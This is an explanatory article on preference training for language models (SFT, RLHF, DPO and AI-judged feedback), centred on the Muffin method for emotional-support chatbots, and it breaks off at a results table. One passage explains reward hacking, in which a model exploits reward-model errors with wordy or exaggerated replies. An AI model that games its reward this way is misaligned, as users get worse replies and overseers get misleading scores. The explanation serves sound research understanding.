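# Reducing unhelpful responses in language models with AI-generated feedback and contrastive objectives

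## What counts as an unhelpful reply, and how preference training works

A language model first learns to predict text, and its developers then train it further to give useful replies. In much of this further training, a judge compares two replies to the same message and picks the better one. The model is then trained to make the better reply more probable relative to the worse one. The judges were originally people, but increasingly they are other language models, whose verdicts researchers call AI feedback.

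Some of the replies that such training should make rarer are well meant. *Incongruent Positivity*, a 2026 study by Almajed and ALdayel of support that misfires, gives a paraphrased example. A student writes, "I am burned out at school and can't study anymore," and gets the reply, "Everyone goes through this. Try drinking more water and walking daily." The reply is true enough, but it presents the student's exhaustion as ordinary and offers advice that would fit almost any complaint.

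The reply about water and walking isn't dangerous, and it might even suit someone who wanted to feel fresher in the afternoon, but it fails this particular student. Safety researchers usually call a reply harmful when it contains something nobody should receive, such as instructions for a weapon or encouragement to suicide, and a reader can often recognise such a reply without knowing who asked. In a refusal, the model declines to engage at all. That is the right answer to a dangerous request, but a polite notice that the system cannot discuss personal matters is unhelpful to a grieving person. The categories therefore overlap at the edges. A filter for dangerous content will still miss most unhelpful replies, because their problem is how poorly they fit the person.

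In psychology and communication theory, "unhelpful" describes attempts at support that backfire. *Muffin* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) applies the term to chatbots that offer emotional support. It classifies a reply as unhelpful if it consistently produces bad outcomes, either by deepening the person's distress or by getting in the way of solving the problem. It classifies all other replies as helpful, even those that do no good. It also draws on the older theories' observation that a single flaw is often enough to make a reply unhelpful. For example, a fluent and relevant reply can still do damage because it shows no sympathy. The paper reports that, under strict criteria, about 30% of replies from MultiESC, a 2022 emotional-support model, were unhelpful. Outside emotional support, the word has a plainer meaning, and a reply may be unhelpful because it ignores half of the instruction.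 In both settings, an unhelpful reply fails the user or makes matters worse, even if it was well intended, and each group of researchers has had to define its own test for that.

### Misplaced positivity

Almajed and ALdayel tested for positivity that does not fit the situation. They gathered posts from four Reddit forums, treating 379 from the forums on stress and grief as severe and 366 from two advice forums as mild. Each post came with a human reply, which for the severe posts was the highest-ranked one. They then generated a second reply to every post with Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a very small open model from Meta, for a total of 1,490 replies.

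Two trained annotators labelled each reply. A "dismissive" reply treated the person's concern as an overreaction. A "minimizing" reply played down the person's feelings with generic or oversimplified advice, as with the burned-out student. An "unrealistic" reply offered impractical optimism, such as telling someone who has failed a test three times that self-belief will fix things. Replies with none of these faults got the label "none".

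| Posts | Replies from | Dismissive | Minimizing | Unrealistic | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | people | 11.9% | 56.8% | 20.0% | 11.2% |
| Mild | model | 3.5% | 19.4% | 1.1% | 76.1% |
| Severe | people | 7.0% | 26.8% | 2.1% | 64.2% |
| Severe | model | 15.4% | 33.0% | 0.5% | 51.0% |

On the mild posts, the model did far better than the people. On the severe posts, the people did better, because they became more careful while the model's rate of dismissive replies rose more than fourfold. (The article's text assigns the "none" percentages to the wrong groups, but its chart and significance tests support the table.) In a separate comparison with a similar result, annotators judged which of two anonymous replies gave more emotional relief. They chose the model's in 65.8% of the mild cases and the human one in 50.1% of the severe cases.

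The annotators agreed closely on the mild posts, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Kappa was only 0.31 on the severe posts, so the labels are least reliable for the posts that matter most. The researchers also sorted posts by forum instead of rating the distress in each one. People on an advice forum have asked for advice, but an annotator looking for sympathy may see a blunt, practical answer there as minimizing. And a model with one billion parameters is a poor guide to what the leading systems of late 2026 would write. The study makes a good case that a reply's fit depends on how serious the problem is, and that a model can respond well to small problems and badly to large ones, but its exact percentages are weak evidence about other models and posts.

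### What imitation leaves out

The obvious remedy is to show the model good replies and have it copy them. This is supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, and it usually comes first after a model has learned to predict text. The trainer takes a prompt $x$ and a good reply $y$, made up of $m$ tokens (words or pieces of words), and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

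Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model with adjustable parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability it gives to the next token of the good reply, given the prompt and the reply's earlier tokens. The loss falls as those probabilities rise, and the formula does not include any bad replies.

Making a good supportive reply more probable can also make a bad one more probable, because the two have a similar tone and length and often the same opening words. Probabilities sum to one, so something else must become less probable, but that decrease can come from the rest of what the model might have written, most of which looks nothing like a supportive reply.

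*ORPO* (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024) shows that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on better replies can also make worse replies more probable. The researchers fine-tuned OPT-350M, a model with 350 million parameters, on only the better replies from a public collection of dialogues in which people had marked one of two replies as better. The probabilities of the better and worse replies rose together, and sometimes the worse replies ended up more probable. This was a pilot study on one small model, and the size of the effect surely depends on how alike the two replies are. But the mechanism is general, because the SFT loss has no term that penalises the worse reply.

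Almajed and ALdayel also used imitation to train two somewhat larger models, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B. After training on replies with strong emotional reactions, 62.1% of Mistral's replies to mild posts and 53.4% of Llama's replies to severe posts still contained minimizing language. Training on replies with weak reactions produced more replies without misplaced positivity. In this experiment, however, an automatic classifier labelled the replies, and on test data it wrongly flagged minimizing in 89% of the replies that had none, so the result is weak evidence at best.

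Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that good demonstrations are also expensive to write, and that qualities such as tone and politeness seldom have one correct answer. Few people could write the ideal message to a burned-out student, but most could say which of two messages they would rather receive.

### From pairs to a reward

A preference pair records such a choice. It consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen reply $y_w$ and a rejected reply $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for "winner" and "loser"). For the student, the rejected reply might be the one about drinking water, and the chosen one might acknowledge the exhaustion and ask what has been hardest. Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that the model learns only coarse distinctions if every rejected reply is obviously bad, and that labels become noisy and expensive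 if the two replies are too similar.

To learn from pairs, one needs a link between the quality of two replies and the chance that a judge prefers one of them. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and a statistical paper on paired comparisons. It supposes that each reply has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

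The left-hand side is the probability that the judge prefers $y_w$. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives about 73%, and a three-point lead gives about 95%. So a judge can sometimes prefer the worse reply, but does so less often as the gap in scores widens.

The model's predictions depend only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 100 to both scores changes no prediction, so the scores have no natural zero, and a preference between two replies doesn't show whether both were bad. If both replies belittle the student's exhaustion but one does so more gently, training still favors the gentler one. The model also assumes that all judges share roughly the same hidden score. Liu and colleagues discuss at length how real annotators differ in expertise and values, and the weak agreement on severe Reddit posts suggests that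 this assumption holds less well when the subject is distress.

Engineers use the formula to train a reward model. They take a language model and replace the layer that outputs the next token with one that outputs a single number. They then train it to minimise $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ over many pairs, which makes the chosen replies score higher than the rejected ones. The trained reward model can score replies that no person has seen.

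Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, uses those scores to change the language model itself. Lambert (2026), in the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lays the process out in three steps: train a model that can follow a user's questions, collect preferences and fit a reward model to them, then let the language model write replies and adjust it so that its replies score well. The last step maximises

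$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The first term is the average score of the model's replies. The second is a penalty for drifting away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally a frozen copy of the model taken after SFT. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, measures this drift. It is the average, over replies sampled from the model in training, of the logarithm of the ratio between each reply's probability under that model and its probability under the reference. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the penalty counts.

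The penalty is there because the reward model only estimates quality. It was trained on a limited set of replies, and its errors can be large on other kinds. Training a language model to maximize the score tends to exploit those errors. The result is reward hacking, in which the score rises but the quality it was meant to measure does not. Liu and colleagues mention repetitive, wordy and stylistically exaggerated replies that score well but that people judge poorly. The penalty keeps the language model's output close to the kind of text for which the scores are informative, but it cannot correct any errors the reward model makes on that text.

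RLHF was the technique behind ChatGPT, and in early 2023 much of the interest in training after the text-prediction stage focused on it. Lambert now treats RLHF as one stage among several. A newer stage rewards answers that a program can check, which suits mathematics and code. No program can check whether a reply has comforted anyone, so preferences remain the main training signal for tone and support.

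### Direct preference optimization

RLHF is cumbersome. It needs a separate reward model, and the language model has to keep writing fresh replies throughout the training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way round both. Their method, DPO, starts from the RLHF objective and a known fact about it: for any reward $r$, the best possible model has the form

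$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

In words, take the reference model's probabilities, multiply up the replies with high rewards, and divide by $Z(x)$ so that the total is one again. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, because it is a sum over every possible reply. But the equation can run backwards. Solving it for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

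The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both replies, so it cancels. What remains contains nothing but probabilities that the two language models can supply. Putting it into the reward model's loss, with the model in training in place of the ideal one, yields the DPO loss for a single pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w)-\rho(y_l)]\big), \qquad \rho(y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

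The log-ratio $\rho(y)$ compares a reply's probability under the model being trained with its probability under the reference model. It is positive if the reply has become more probable and negative if it has become less so. The loss falls when the chosen reply's log-ratio rises and, because of the minus sign in front of $\rho(y_l)$, when the rejected reply's log-ratio falls. Multiplying the difference between the two log-ratios by $\beta$ gives the margin, which $\sigma$ converts into the probability that the judge would choose $y_w$. The $-\log$ makes the loss large when that probability is small.

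At the start of training, the model and the reference are identical, so both log-ratios and the margin are zero, and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or 0.693. Suppose that after some training the chosen reply has a log-ratio of +2 and the rejected reply one of −3, and that $\beta$ is 0.1. The chosen reply is now about seven times as probable as before, and the rejected reply about a twentieth as probable. The margin is $0.1 \times (2-(-3)) = 0.5$. Since $\sigma(0.5)$ is about 0.622, these large changes in probability have reduced the loss by less than a third, to about 0.474.

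The loss falls this slowly because $\beta$ is small. With $\beta = 0.5$, the same two log-ratios would give a margin of 2.5 and a loss of only 0.079, and the pair would contribute little more to training. A larger $\beta$ therefore tends to keep the model closer to the reference, as it does in RLHF, where $\beta$ weights the penalty for drifting from the reference.

Each training step moves the parameters in the direction

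$$\beta\,\sigma(-\text{margin})\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big].$$

The bracket is the SFT update for the chosen reply minus the SFT update for the rejected one. The factor in front, $\sigma(-\text{margin})$, sets the pair's weight. In the example above, it has dropped from 0.5 to about 0.38. If the model still ranked the pair wrongly, it would be above 0.5. Training therefore focuses mostly on pairs the model gets wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting could make a model's output degenerate.

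The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios. Log-ratios of −1 and −6 also give a margin of 0.5 and a loss of 0.474, but the good reply's probability has then fallen to a little over a third of its starting value. Unlike SFT, DPO lowers the probability of the bad reply relative to the good one, but it does not guarantee that it will raise the good reply's probability. If both probabilities fall, the lost probability goes to replies that nobody has judged.

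In 2023 experiments on models of up to six billion parameters, DPO beat standard RLHF at controlling the sentiment of generated text, and matched or beat it at summarization and single-turn dialogue. Liu and colleagues conclude from later theoretical work that a separate reward model can be the better option when preference data are scarce or the assumptions about preferences are wrong, and that DPO is most attractive when the language model is flexible enough to capture the preferences directly. Standard DPO also relies on offline pairs, which researchers collect before training starts, so it gets no feedback on the new replies the model writes during training. One way to address this is to use online pairs, which come from the model as it trains.

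Contrastive objectives are losses that compare a better reply with a worse one, and DPO is the best known. Hong and colleagues' ORPO combines the ordinary SFT loss with a penalty on the rejected reply and drops the reference model. Wang and colleagues used a margin loss for Muffin.

### Changing the judge

These formulas don't depend on who chose $y_w$ over $y_l$, so AI feedback uses the same losses but has a judge model supply the labels instead of a person. The practice goes back to Constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2022. As Liu and colleagues describe it, a model criticised and revised its own replies using written principles, and in a second stage an AI evaluator picked the better of two replies to produce preference labels for further training. Researchers call the method RLAIF, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, when such labels replace the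 human ones in RLHF.

For the same money, a judge model can compare far more replies than human annotators can, and in some experiments its labels have worked about as well as theirs. But training then fits the probability that the judge model prefers a reply, which reflects a user's preference only as far as the two agree. If the judge model tends to favour brisk, cheerful advice, DPO will make such advice more probable, and the loss will fall just as smoothly as it would with good labels.

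This is a worry for emotional support, because the small Llama model in Almajed and ALdayel's study wrote its worst replies to the people in the most distress. Judging a reply may well be easier than writing one, but trained human annotators struggled to agree on the posts from those people. Asking a judge model only which reply is better also leaves it unclear which quality determined the choice. The model can instead rate each reply on separate criteria, such as empathy or coherence, but someone then has to decide how to combine the ratings into one label.

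## Muffin's method: three criteria and a margin loss

Muffin improves existing chatbots built by other researchers. Wang and colleagues took five emotional-support models, had each one write ten replies to every prompt in its own training data, and used a judge model to label each reply helpful or unhelpful. They then trained each chatbot a little further, with a loss that favours its helpful replies over its unhelpful ones. The prompts come from ESConv, a public collection of about 1,000 conversations between a person seeking help and a supporter. The extra training does not change a chatbot's architecture or how it generates replies, so in principle the method suits any such model.

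Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with someone whose fiancé left the day before, and who has nobody to talk to because family and friends never liked him. BlenderBot, an open chatbot from 2021, asked with little sympathy whether the person had considered therapy. MultiESC said it was sorry and then proposed asking the fiancé's family, which makes little sense in the conversation. KEMI, a 2023 model, suggested talking to the parents, though the person hadn't asked for that advice and had just explained why it wouldn't work. These faults correspond to Muffin's three criteria, which are empathy, counselling skill and coherence.

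### Training the judge

The judge is a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model. Wang and colleagues tuned it with LoRA, which freezes a model's original weights and trains small matrices added alongside them. Each training example contained a conversation, the supporter's latest message, a list of possible classes and the correct one. The trained judge classifies every reply three times, once per criterion.

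The examples for empathy are about 3,000 pairs of posts and replies from online mental-health support, which Sharma and colleagues published in 2020. Annotators had rated each reply on whether it expressed warmth, showed an understanding of the person's feelings, or asked about feelings the person hadn't mentioned. Muffin counts a reply as unhelpful only if it does none of these. The original rating scheme counted a reply that only gave advice or information as showing no empathy. Wang and colleagues thought this too harsh when the person had asked for advice, so they used GPT-4 to find such cases, checked by hand whether the advice was reasonable, and passed the reply if it was.

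The examples for counselling skill are 17,000 pairs from peer-support forums, which Welivita and Pu published in 2022. Their labels follow a coding scheme for motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that tries to draw out people's own reasons to change. Replies that break with the style count as unhelpful, including unrequested advice, orders, warnings and confrontation, such as insisting that someone is an alcoholic when they deny it. All other replies count as acceptable, including yes-or-no questions and supporters' stories about their own lives.

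No suitable dataset existed for coherence, so Wang and colleagues made one from about 4,000 replies in ESConv. They treated each original reply as coherent and created two incoherent versions of it. One was simply a reply from a different conversation. For the other, GPT-4 changed key words so that the reply contradicted the conversation or wandered off its topic. One incoherent reply asks a person who has just described depression to explain why they are enjoying themselves. This produced about 12,000 examples. (The paper gives 22,000 as the total for all three datasets, although the separate figures add up to about 32,000.)

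Wang and colleagues held back a tenth of the examples as a test set and compared the tuned judge with three models they had not tuned. They queried GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between December 2023 and January 2024, so the comparison is now dated. The table gives accuracy as a percentage.

| Judge | Empathy | Skill | Coherence | Aggregated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B, untuned | 19.09 | 84.96 | 33.31 | 59.08 |
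| GPT-3.5 | 81.88 | 69.56 | 33.47 | 57.11 |
| GPT-4 | 69.58 | 79.01 | 78.76 | 78.01 |
| LLaMA 7B, tuned | 83.50 | 90.43 | 92.98 | 90.72 |

The untuned LLaMA gave nearly the same favourable answer to every example, so its accuracy is roughly the share of acceptable examples in each test set. Only about 19% of the empathy examples were acceptable, so a judge that called every reply unhelpful would have scored 81%, less than three points below the tuned judge. On skill, a judge that passed everything would have scored 85%. The F1 score is more informative than accuracy here because it counts both classes equally and gives a constant answer less than 50. The tuned judge's F1 was 74 on empathy, 82 on skill and 92 on coherence. It had therefore learned to tell acceptable replies from unacceptable ones to some degree on all three criteria, though it was weakest on empathy. Its high coherence score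 comes from artificial errors, which may be easier to spot than a chatbot's own.

Each dataset has labels for only one criterion, and the judge's headline accuracy of 90.72% is almost exactly the average of its three accuracies, weighted by dataset size. It doesn't measure how often the judge is right about whether a reply is unhelpful overall, which is the verdict the training uses. In a smaller check of that overall verdict, an annotator labelled 200 replies from ESConv and from the models, and agreed with the judge on 88% of them. Where they disagreed, the judge was usually stricter.

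### One failed criterion is enough

Muffin labels a reply 1 (helpful) if it passes all three criteria and 0 (unhelpful) if it fails any. The rule comes from the theories of supportive communication by Burleson and others, in which unhelpful messages often go wrong in just one respect.

The rule labels every reply with a single flaw unhelpful, which goes further than the theory that unhelpful replies often have a single flaw. A slightly abrupt but practical suggestion may leave someone better off, and Muffin's own definition of "unhelpful" covers only replies that consistently produce bad outcomes. The rule is a cautious choice for a chatbot that talks to people in distress, but it makes the label broad.

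Its effect is clear from the version of BlenderBot that Wang and colleagues used, a small model fine-tuned on ESConv. Before Muffin's training, 81.22% of its replies passed on empathy, 90.43% on skill and 80.69% on coherence. If failures on the three criteria were independent, the share passing all three would be

$$0.8122 \times 0.9043 \times 0.8069 \approx 0.593,$$

or 59.3%. The actual share was 64.83%, so the failures cluster: a reply that fails one criterion is more likely than average to fail another. But they overlap only in part. If they had overlapped completely, 80.69% of replies would have passed. As it was, the rule rejected 35% of replies, though no single criterion rejected as many as 20%. The estimate that 30% of MultiESC's replies were unhelpful comes from the same rule, and no single criterion rejected more than 17% of those.

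Combining verdicts this way also accumulates the judge's mistakes. Suppose it wrongly fails 5% of good replies on each criterion, and these errors are independent. A reply with no faults would then pass all three only 86% of the time. This may partly explain why the judge was stricter than the annotator.

### From ten replies to a loss

Wang and colleagues generated the replies with diverse beam search. Ordinary beam search builds a reply word by word while keeping several of the most probable partial versions, which often end up nearly identical. Diverse beam search divides these versions into groups and penalises a group for choosing the same words as the others. With ten groups of one version each, it produces $K = 10$ different replies that are fairly probable under the chatbot. Such replies are useful for training because an unhelpful reply that the chatbot would almost never give hardly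 needs suppressing. The resulting pairs are offline, even though the chatbot wrote the replies itself.

The loss needs a measure of how probable each reply is. A long reply has a lower total probability than a short one simply because it has more tokens, so Muffin uses a length-normalised log-probability,

$$P_i = \frac{1}{|y_i|^{\alpha}}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x, y_{i,<t}),$$

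where $y_i$ is the $i$-th reply and $|y_i|$ its length in tokens. Wang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1, which makes $P_i$ the average log-probability per token. If $l_i$ is the reply's label, the contrastive loss for one prompt is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cl}} = \frac{1}{2K}\sum_i\sum_{j\neq i}\max\big(0,\,-(l_i-l_j)(P_i-P_j+\lambda)\big).$$

The constant $\lambda$, set to 0.01, is meant to be the margin by which a helpful reply should beat an unhelpful one.

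Pairs with equal labels contribute nothing to the loss, because $l_i - l_j$ is zero. If seven of the ten replies are helpful and three are not, only the 21 mixed pairs can affect the loss. If all ten are unhelpful, the contrastive loss is zero and provides no training signal. The loss also does not distinguish a reply that failed one criterion from one that failed all three.

Now take one helpful reply with an average log-probability of −2.1 and one unhelpful reply with −1.9. Per token, the chatbot gives them typical probabilities of about 12% and 15%, so it leans towards the wrong one. The double sum visits the pair twice, once in each order. When the helpful reply comes first, the label difference is 1 and the term is

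$$\max\big(0,\,-(-2.1+1.9+0.01)\big)=0.19.$$

With the unhelpful reply first, the label difference is −1 and the term is

$$\max\big(0,\,-1.9+2.1+0.01\big)=0.21.$$

The two terms add up to 0.40, and dividing by $2K = 20$ gives a contribution of 0.02. Training can reduce this by raising $P$ for the helpful reply, lowering it for the unhelpful one, or both. If the two values were swapped, so that $P$ was 0.2 higher for the helpful reply, both terms would be zero.

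The terms differ because the margin has the wrong sign in one of them, which looks like a slip in the formula. Let $d$ be the helpful reply's lead, which is −0.2 here. The terms are then $\max(0, -d-\lambda)$ and $\max(0, \lambda-d)$. The second reaches zero once the helpful reply leads by 0.01, as intended, but the first is already zero when the helpful reply trails by 0.01. As printed, the formula gives a full-strength gradient while the helpful reply is more than 0.01 behind, half strength until it is 0.01 ahead, and none after that. This makes almost no practical difference because the margin is so small. A consistent version would have given 0.42 in the example instead of 0.40.

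A lead of 0.01 per token is a modest target. For two replies of 20 tokens each, it makes the helpful one about 22% more probable than the unhelpful one, and the loss for that pair is then zero.

Wang and colleagues add the ordinary imitation loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$, computed on the human supporter's reply in ESConv, to keep the chatbot from straying too far from how people answered. The full loss is $\beta_{\text{cl}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{cl}} + \beta_{\text{gen}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$, with both weights set to 1. They trained for one pass over the data at a low learning rate of $3\times10^{-5}$.

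### A hinge where DPO has a sigmoid

A loss of the form $\max(0, \cdot)$ is called a hinge loss because its graph is a sloping line that bends to flat at one point. DPO uses the smooth function $-\log\sigma$ instead. Both losses give a steady gradient on pairs that the model ranks badly wrong. Once a pair is in the right order, the hinge loss's gradient soon drops to zero, while DPO's keeps shrinking but never reaches zero.

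Muffin also has no reference model, and this changes what counts as the right order. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, show the connection by letting DPO's $\beta$ grow very large. Let $\delta_\theta$ be the log-probability of the better reply minus that of the worse one under the model in training, and $\delta_{\text{ref}}$ the same gap under the reference. The DPO loss divided by $\beta$ then approaches

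$$\max(0,\;\delta_{\text{ref}}-\delta_\theta).$$

This is a hinge loss whose target is the reference model's score for the better reply minus its score for the worse one. If the reference model scores the worse reply higher, the target is negative, and the trained model can meet it while still scoring the worse reply higher. Muffin's target is the same for every pair, regardless of how the starting model scored the replies.

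Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, give an example with $\beta = 1$. The reference has a gap of −3 and the model has improved to −1, so the model still gives the worse reply almost three times the probability of the better one. Yet DPO's weight on the pair has already dropped from 0.5 to about 0.12. With the more usual $\beta$ of 0.1, the weight would be 0.45, so the problem becomes serious only when the gaps are much larger, as they can be for long replies. Reference models often give the worse reply a higher probability. In UltraFeedback, a large set of AI-judged replies, the researchers found that even a reference model that had already gone through preference training did so in about 45% of the pairs.

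Hinge losses have not obviously benefited from the fixed target in practice. Yang and colleagues compared several losses on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open Meta model much larger than the small BlenderBot. The losses closest to Muffin's were SLiC-HF and RRHF, two methods from 2023 that combine a hinge with an imitation term. The comparison used AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares each reply with one from GPT-4, and the win rates were corrected for the judge's preference for long answers. The starting model's win rate was 13.5%. SLiC-HF raised it to 15.1% and RRHF to 16.4%, while DPO raised it to 25.1%. SimPO, which has a sigmoid but no reference model, reached 25.9%, so the lack of a reference model probably doesn't explain the hinge losses' lower scores. The comparison covers only one model and general instructions, and it was made to promote a new variant of DPO. Still, a researcher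 starting today would have little reason to choose a hinge by default.

### Good replies can become less probable too

Like the DPO loss, Muffin's contrastive loss depends only on a difference, so it can fall even as the better reply becomes less probable. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, explain when this happens. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two replies' log-probabilities, that is, the directions in which the parameters would have to move to make each reply more probable. A small DPO step changes the log-probabilities roughly in proportion to

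$$\Delta\log\pi(y_w)\;\propto\;\|g_w\|^2 - g_w\!\cdot g_l, \qquad \Delta\log\pi(y_l)\;\propto\; g_w\!\cdot g_l-\|g_l\|^2.$$

The product $g_w\cdot g_l$ measures how much raising the probability of one reply also raises that of the other. Suppose $\|g_w\|^2$ is 4 and $\|g_l\|^2$ is 9. If the product is 2, the better reply changes by +2 and the worse one by −7. If the replies have more in common and the product is 5, the changes are −1 and −4. The gap still widens, so the loss falls, but the better reply has become less probable. The same reasoning applies to Muffin's hinge, with each gradient divided by the length of its reply.

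The product tends to be large when the two replies share wording. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues tested this by using DPO to train GPT-2 small to state whether a message was positive or negative. The correct answer became more probable when the whole answer was one word, but less probable when both answers continued with the same word, "sentiment", and it fell further when they shared a longer ending. Their analysis suggests that, up to the first difference, training raises and lowers the same predictions, so the effects cancel out. After it, the contexts are similar but not identical, so making the shared words less probable in the wrong answer also makes them less probable in the right one. Ten replies from one chatbot to one message are likely to share much of their phrasing, so Muffin's pairs are susceptible to this effect.

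Later work has found the same pattern in other models. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) reports an experiment on a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, in which the preferred reply's probability rose slowly and then declined. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports a sharp drop on both training and test data. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports that the probabilities of the preferred and rejected replies both fell in Pythia-410M, another small model, even as the gap between them improved. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (February 2026) cites eleven earlier papers on the effect.

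One cause is the logarithm in the loss. Cutting a reply's probability from 1% to 0.1% lowers its log-probability by 2.3, but adding the same 0.9 percentage points to a reply at 50% raises its log-probability by less than 0.02. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) argues that the rejected reply can therefore dominate training, and that probability then drifts towards replies outside the data.

The danger is easier to see in a model with only three possible replies. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) gives an example that starts with probabilities of 0.4 for a rejected reply, 0.3 for a preferred one and 0.3 for one that nobody has judged. Suppose training cuts the rejected reply's score to 0.02 and the preferred reply's to 0.10, but leaves the unjudged reply's at 0.3. When the scores are rescaled to sum to one, the preferred reply has a probability of 24% and the unjudged reply has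 71%. The model has learned the preference correctly, but it usually gives the unjudged reply, which may be worse than the other two.

An imitation term counters this by adding a separate push towards a good reply. In the example with a product of 5, suppose that the imitation term applies to the preferred reply and doubles the weight on its gradient. The preferred reply's change becomes $2\times4-5=+3$, but the worse reply's change becomes $2\times5-9=+1$, so it becomes more probable too. The gap still widens, but by 2 instead of 3. Because the method is meant to make unhelpful replies rarer, the weight on imitation has to balance the risk of making good replies less probable against the risk of making bad ones more probable.

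In experiments on summarising Reddit posts, Yuan, Zeng and colleagues found that DPO lowered the probabilities of both the better and the worse reply, while four losses with an explicit term for the better reply, including SLiC-HF and RRHF, consistently raised that reply's probability. *SLIME* (Afanasyev and Iov, 2026) provides more direct evidence that such a term can improve the replies themselves. Like Muffin's, its loss has no reference model and combines a hinge on average log-probabilities with an imitation term, but it also stops the rejected reply's tokens from becoming too improbable. Gemma3-4B, an open Google model, scored 6.15 when trained with this loss and tested on MT-Bench, a set of conversations that a judge model grades out of ten. Without the imitation term the score fell to 5.21, close to DPO's 5.15, and removing any other part of the loss hurt the score less.

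An imitation term is not always so valuable. Yuan, Yu and colleagues added one to DPO and tried five weights. The best weight raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 24.3% to 26.1% but left the uncorrected rate at 21.9%. DPO already uses a reference model to limit how far training moves the model, which may explain why imitation added so little. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, all four methods with an imitation term scored well below DPO, with win rates between 15% and 17%. These methods differ from DPO in other ways too, but the result is consistent with the idea that imitation can limit the improvement of a model that already writes well.

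Muffin's chatbots were much weaker than these models and had already learned from the ESConv replies, so continuing to imitate those replies probably did little harm. But Muffin's imitation term protects the chatbot's own helpful replies less directly than the other methods do, because it raises the probability of the human supporter's reply and helps the chatbot's replies only as far as they resemble it. The small margin may protect them more. SLIME's hinge keeps widening the gap until the better reply leads by 1.5 per token, 150 times Muffin's target, so Muffin stops lowering the probability of an unhelpful reply much sooner.

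## Muffin's results on five emotional-support models

All five chatbots in the Muffin experiments were trained on ESConv, a set of 1,053 conversations averaging about 30 messages each. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) describe how they collected it in *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems*. The supporters were crowdworkers who had to pass a course in supportive conversation, which only 425 of 5,449 applicants did. Before writing a message, the supporter chose one of eight strategies, such as asking a question or making a suggestion. The people seeking help rated the intensity of their negative emotion from 1 to 5, and the average fell from 4.04 before the conversation to 2.14 after it, partly because a drop in this rating was one of the criteria for keeping a conversation.

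The chatbots differ in what they add to this data:

- BlenderBot is a general chatbot from Facebook, which Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*. The version here is the smallest one.
- BlenderBot-Joint, which Liu and colleagues built from the same model, picks a strategy and then writes a reply to match.
- TransESC, from the 2023 paper of that name by Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, tracks how the topic, the strategy and the person's emotion change from turn to turn.
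- KEMI, from *Knowledge-enhanced Mixed-initiative Dialogue System for Emotional Support Conversations* by Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), looks up similar cases in a large graph of mental-health conversations.
- MultiESC, from *Improving Multi-turn Emotional Support Dialogue Generation with Lookahead Strategy Planning* by Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2022), chooses a strategy by estimating how the person will feel a few turns later.

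MultiESC has about 146 million parameters and the other four are built on a model with 90 million, so all five are now outdated. *Before and After ChatGPT* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) traces the field's move from specialised systems to general-purpose language models. In a small comparison in *Emotional Supporters often Use Multiple Strategies in a Single Turn* (2025), raters scored replies from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 above those of specialised models and those of the human supporters. ESConv is still used as a test, for example on GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in *ESC-Skills* (2026). Muffin's results are therefore more useful as evidence about a training method than as a guide to current chatbots.

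### Replies that passed all three criteria

Wang and colleagues had the judge model grade one reply per prompt from each chatbot, before and after Muffin's training. They then repeated the test with ten replies per prompt, generated with the same diverse beam search used to produce the training replies. The table shows the percentage of replies that passed all three checks, for empathy, skill and coherence.

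| Starting model | One reply: before | After | Change | Ten replies: before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
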